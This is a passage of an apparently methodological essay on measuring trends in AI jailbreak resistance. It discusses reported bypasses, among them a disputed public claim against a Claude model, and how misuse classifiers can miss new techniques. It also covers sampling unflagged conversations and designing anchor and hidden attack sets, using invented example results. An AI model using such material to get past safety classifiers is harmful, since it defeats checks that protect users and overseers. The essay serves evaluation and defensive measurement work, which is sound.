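Real attacks leave records that do not depend on a test set. People post jailbreaks online, companies publish reports of misuse, and classifiers flag suspicious conversations. These records show which techniques are in circulation and can reveal methods that no red team had thought of. They do not give a success rate, because the number of successes on record is a product of three unknown quantities:

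recorded successes = attempts × success rate × share of successes that someone detects and reports

If reports of a technique double, the technique may have become more popular or more effective, or people may have become better at spotting it. Jailbreaks posted on social media are an especially selective sample, since few people publish their failures. Davies points out that these posts often involve requests that developers defend against only lightly, so they can make a model look easy to break even when its safeguards against biological misuse hold up well.

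Definitions of a successful bypass also vary. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes a public claim to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Both sides could be right if the bypass overcame an ordinary refusal but not the classifier behind it. There is no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic has proposed a framework. Until researchers share one, counts of reported jailbreaks will mix trivial bypasses with serious ones.

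Classifier flags can fall while undetected misuse rises. Suppose users make 10,000 harmful attempts in each of two quarters. The classifier flags 9,500 in the first quarter but only 8,000 in the second, because a new technique gets past it. Flags have fallen by 16%, which looks like less misuse, but undetected attempts have risen from 500 to 2,000.

A company can estimate how many successful attacks it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. The sample has to be large because harmful conversations are rare. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 contained a successful attack, reviewers who read 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of finding none. Sampling more heavily from accounts with earlier flags would find more cases, and the company could then weight the results to represent all users.

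### What a valid trend requires

A study that claims to measure change in guardrails over time needs at least four things:

- An unchanged anchor set: the same goals and attacks, sent to every release, so that the series has a constant reference.
- A refreshed hidden set: new attacks for each round, which no developer has seen and which the team does not select for breaking one particular model.
- Old models run again: when the judge changes, the team scores the earlier models' responses with the new one, and sends the new attacks to the earlier models as well.
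- Fixed effort: the same number of attempts, budget and level of expertise for each model.

These invented results show why the first two belong together:

| | Anchor set from 2025 | Hidden set written in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 40% | 44% |
| 2026 model | 8% | 30% |
| Fall in attack success rate | 32 points | 14 points |

The two sets are about equally hard for the 2025 model. The 2026 model improves on both, but by 18 points more on the anchor set, whose attacks it could have learned about. With 200 goals in each set and one attempt at each, that difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The improvement on the anchor set is more than twice the improvement on the hidden set, so the anchor set alone would have overstated the progress against new attacks. If the 2025 model had not been rerun, and only the hidden set had been used, the remaining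 comparison would have been this year's 30% with last year's 40%, which mixes a change in the test with a change in the model.

Effort is the hardest condition to keep constant when the attackers are human. A tester who broke last year's model already knows how and could break it again in minutes. One solution is to recruit new testers of similar experience for each round and randomly assign them to old or new models without telling them which they have.

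Old models also become unavailable. Helm and colleagues warn that this has already happened to some of the versions they tested. A team can link successive rounds through the models that are still available, but errors accumulate. If each link has an independent margin of error of 9 points, the combined margin across four links is 18 points. Open-weight models are better for linking rounds because anyone can store a copy and run it unchanged years later, provided the team also keeps the original software and settings.
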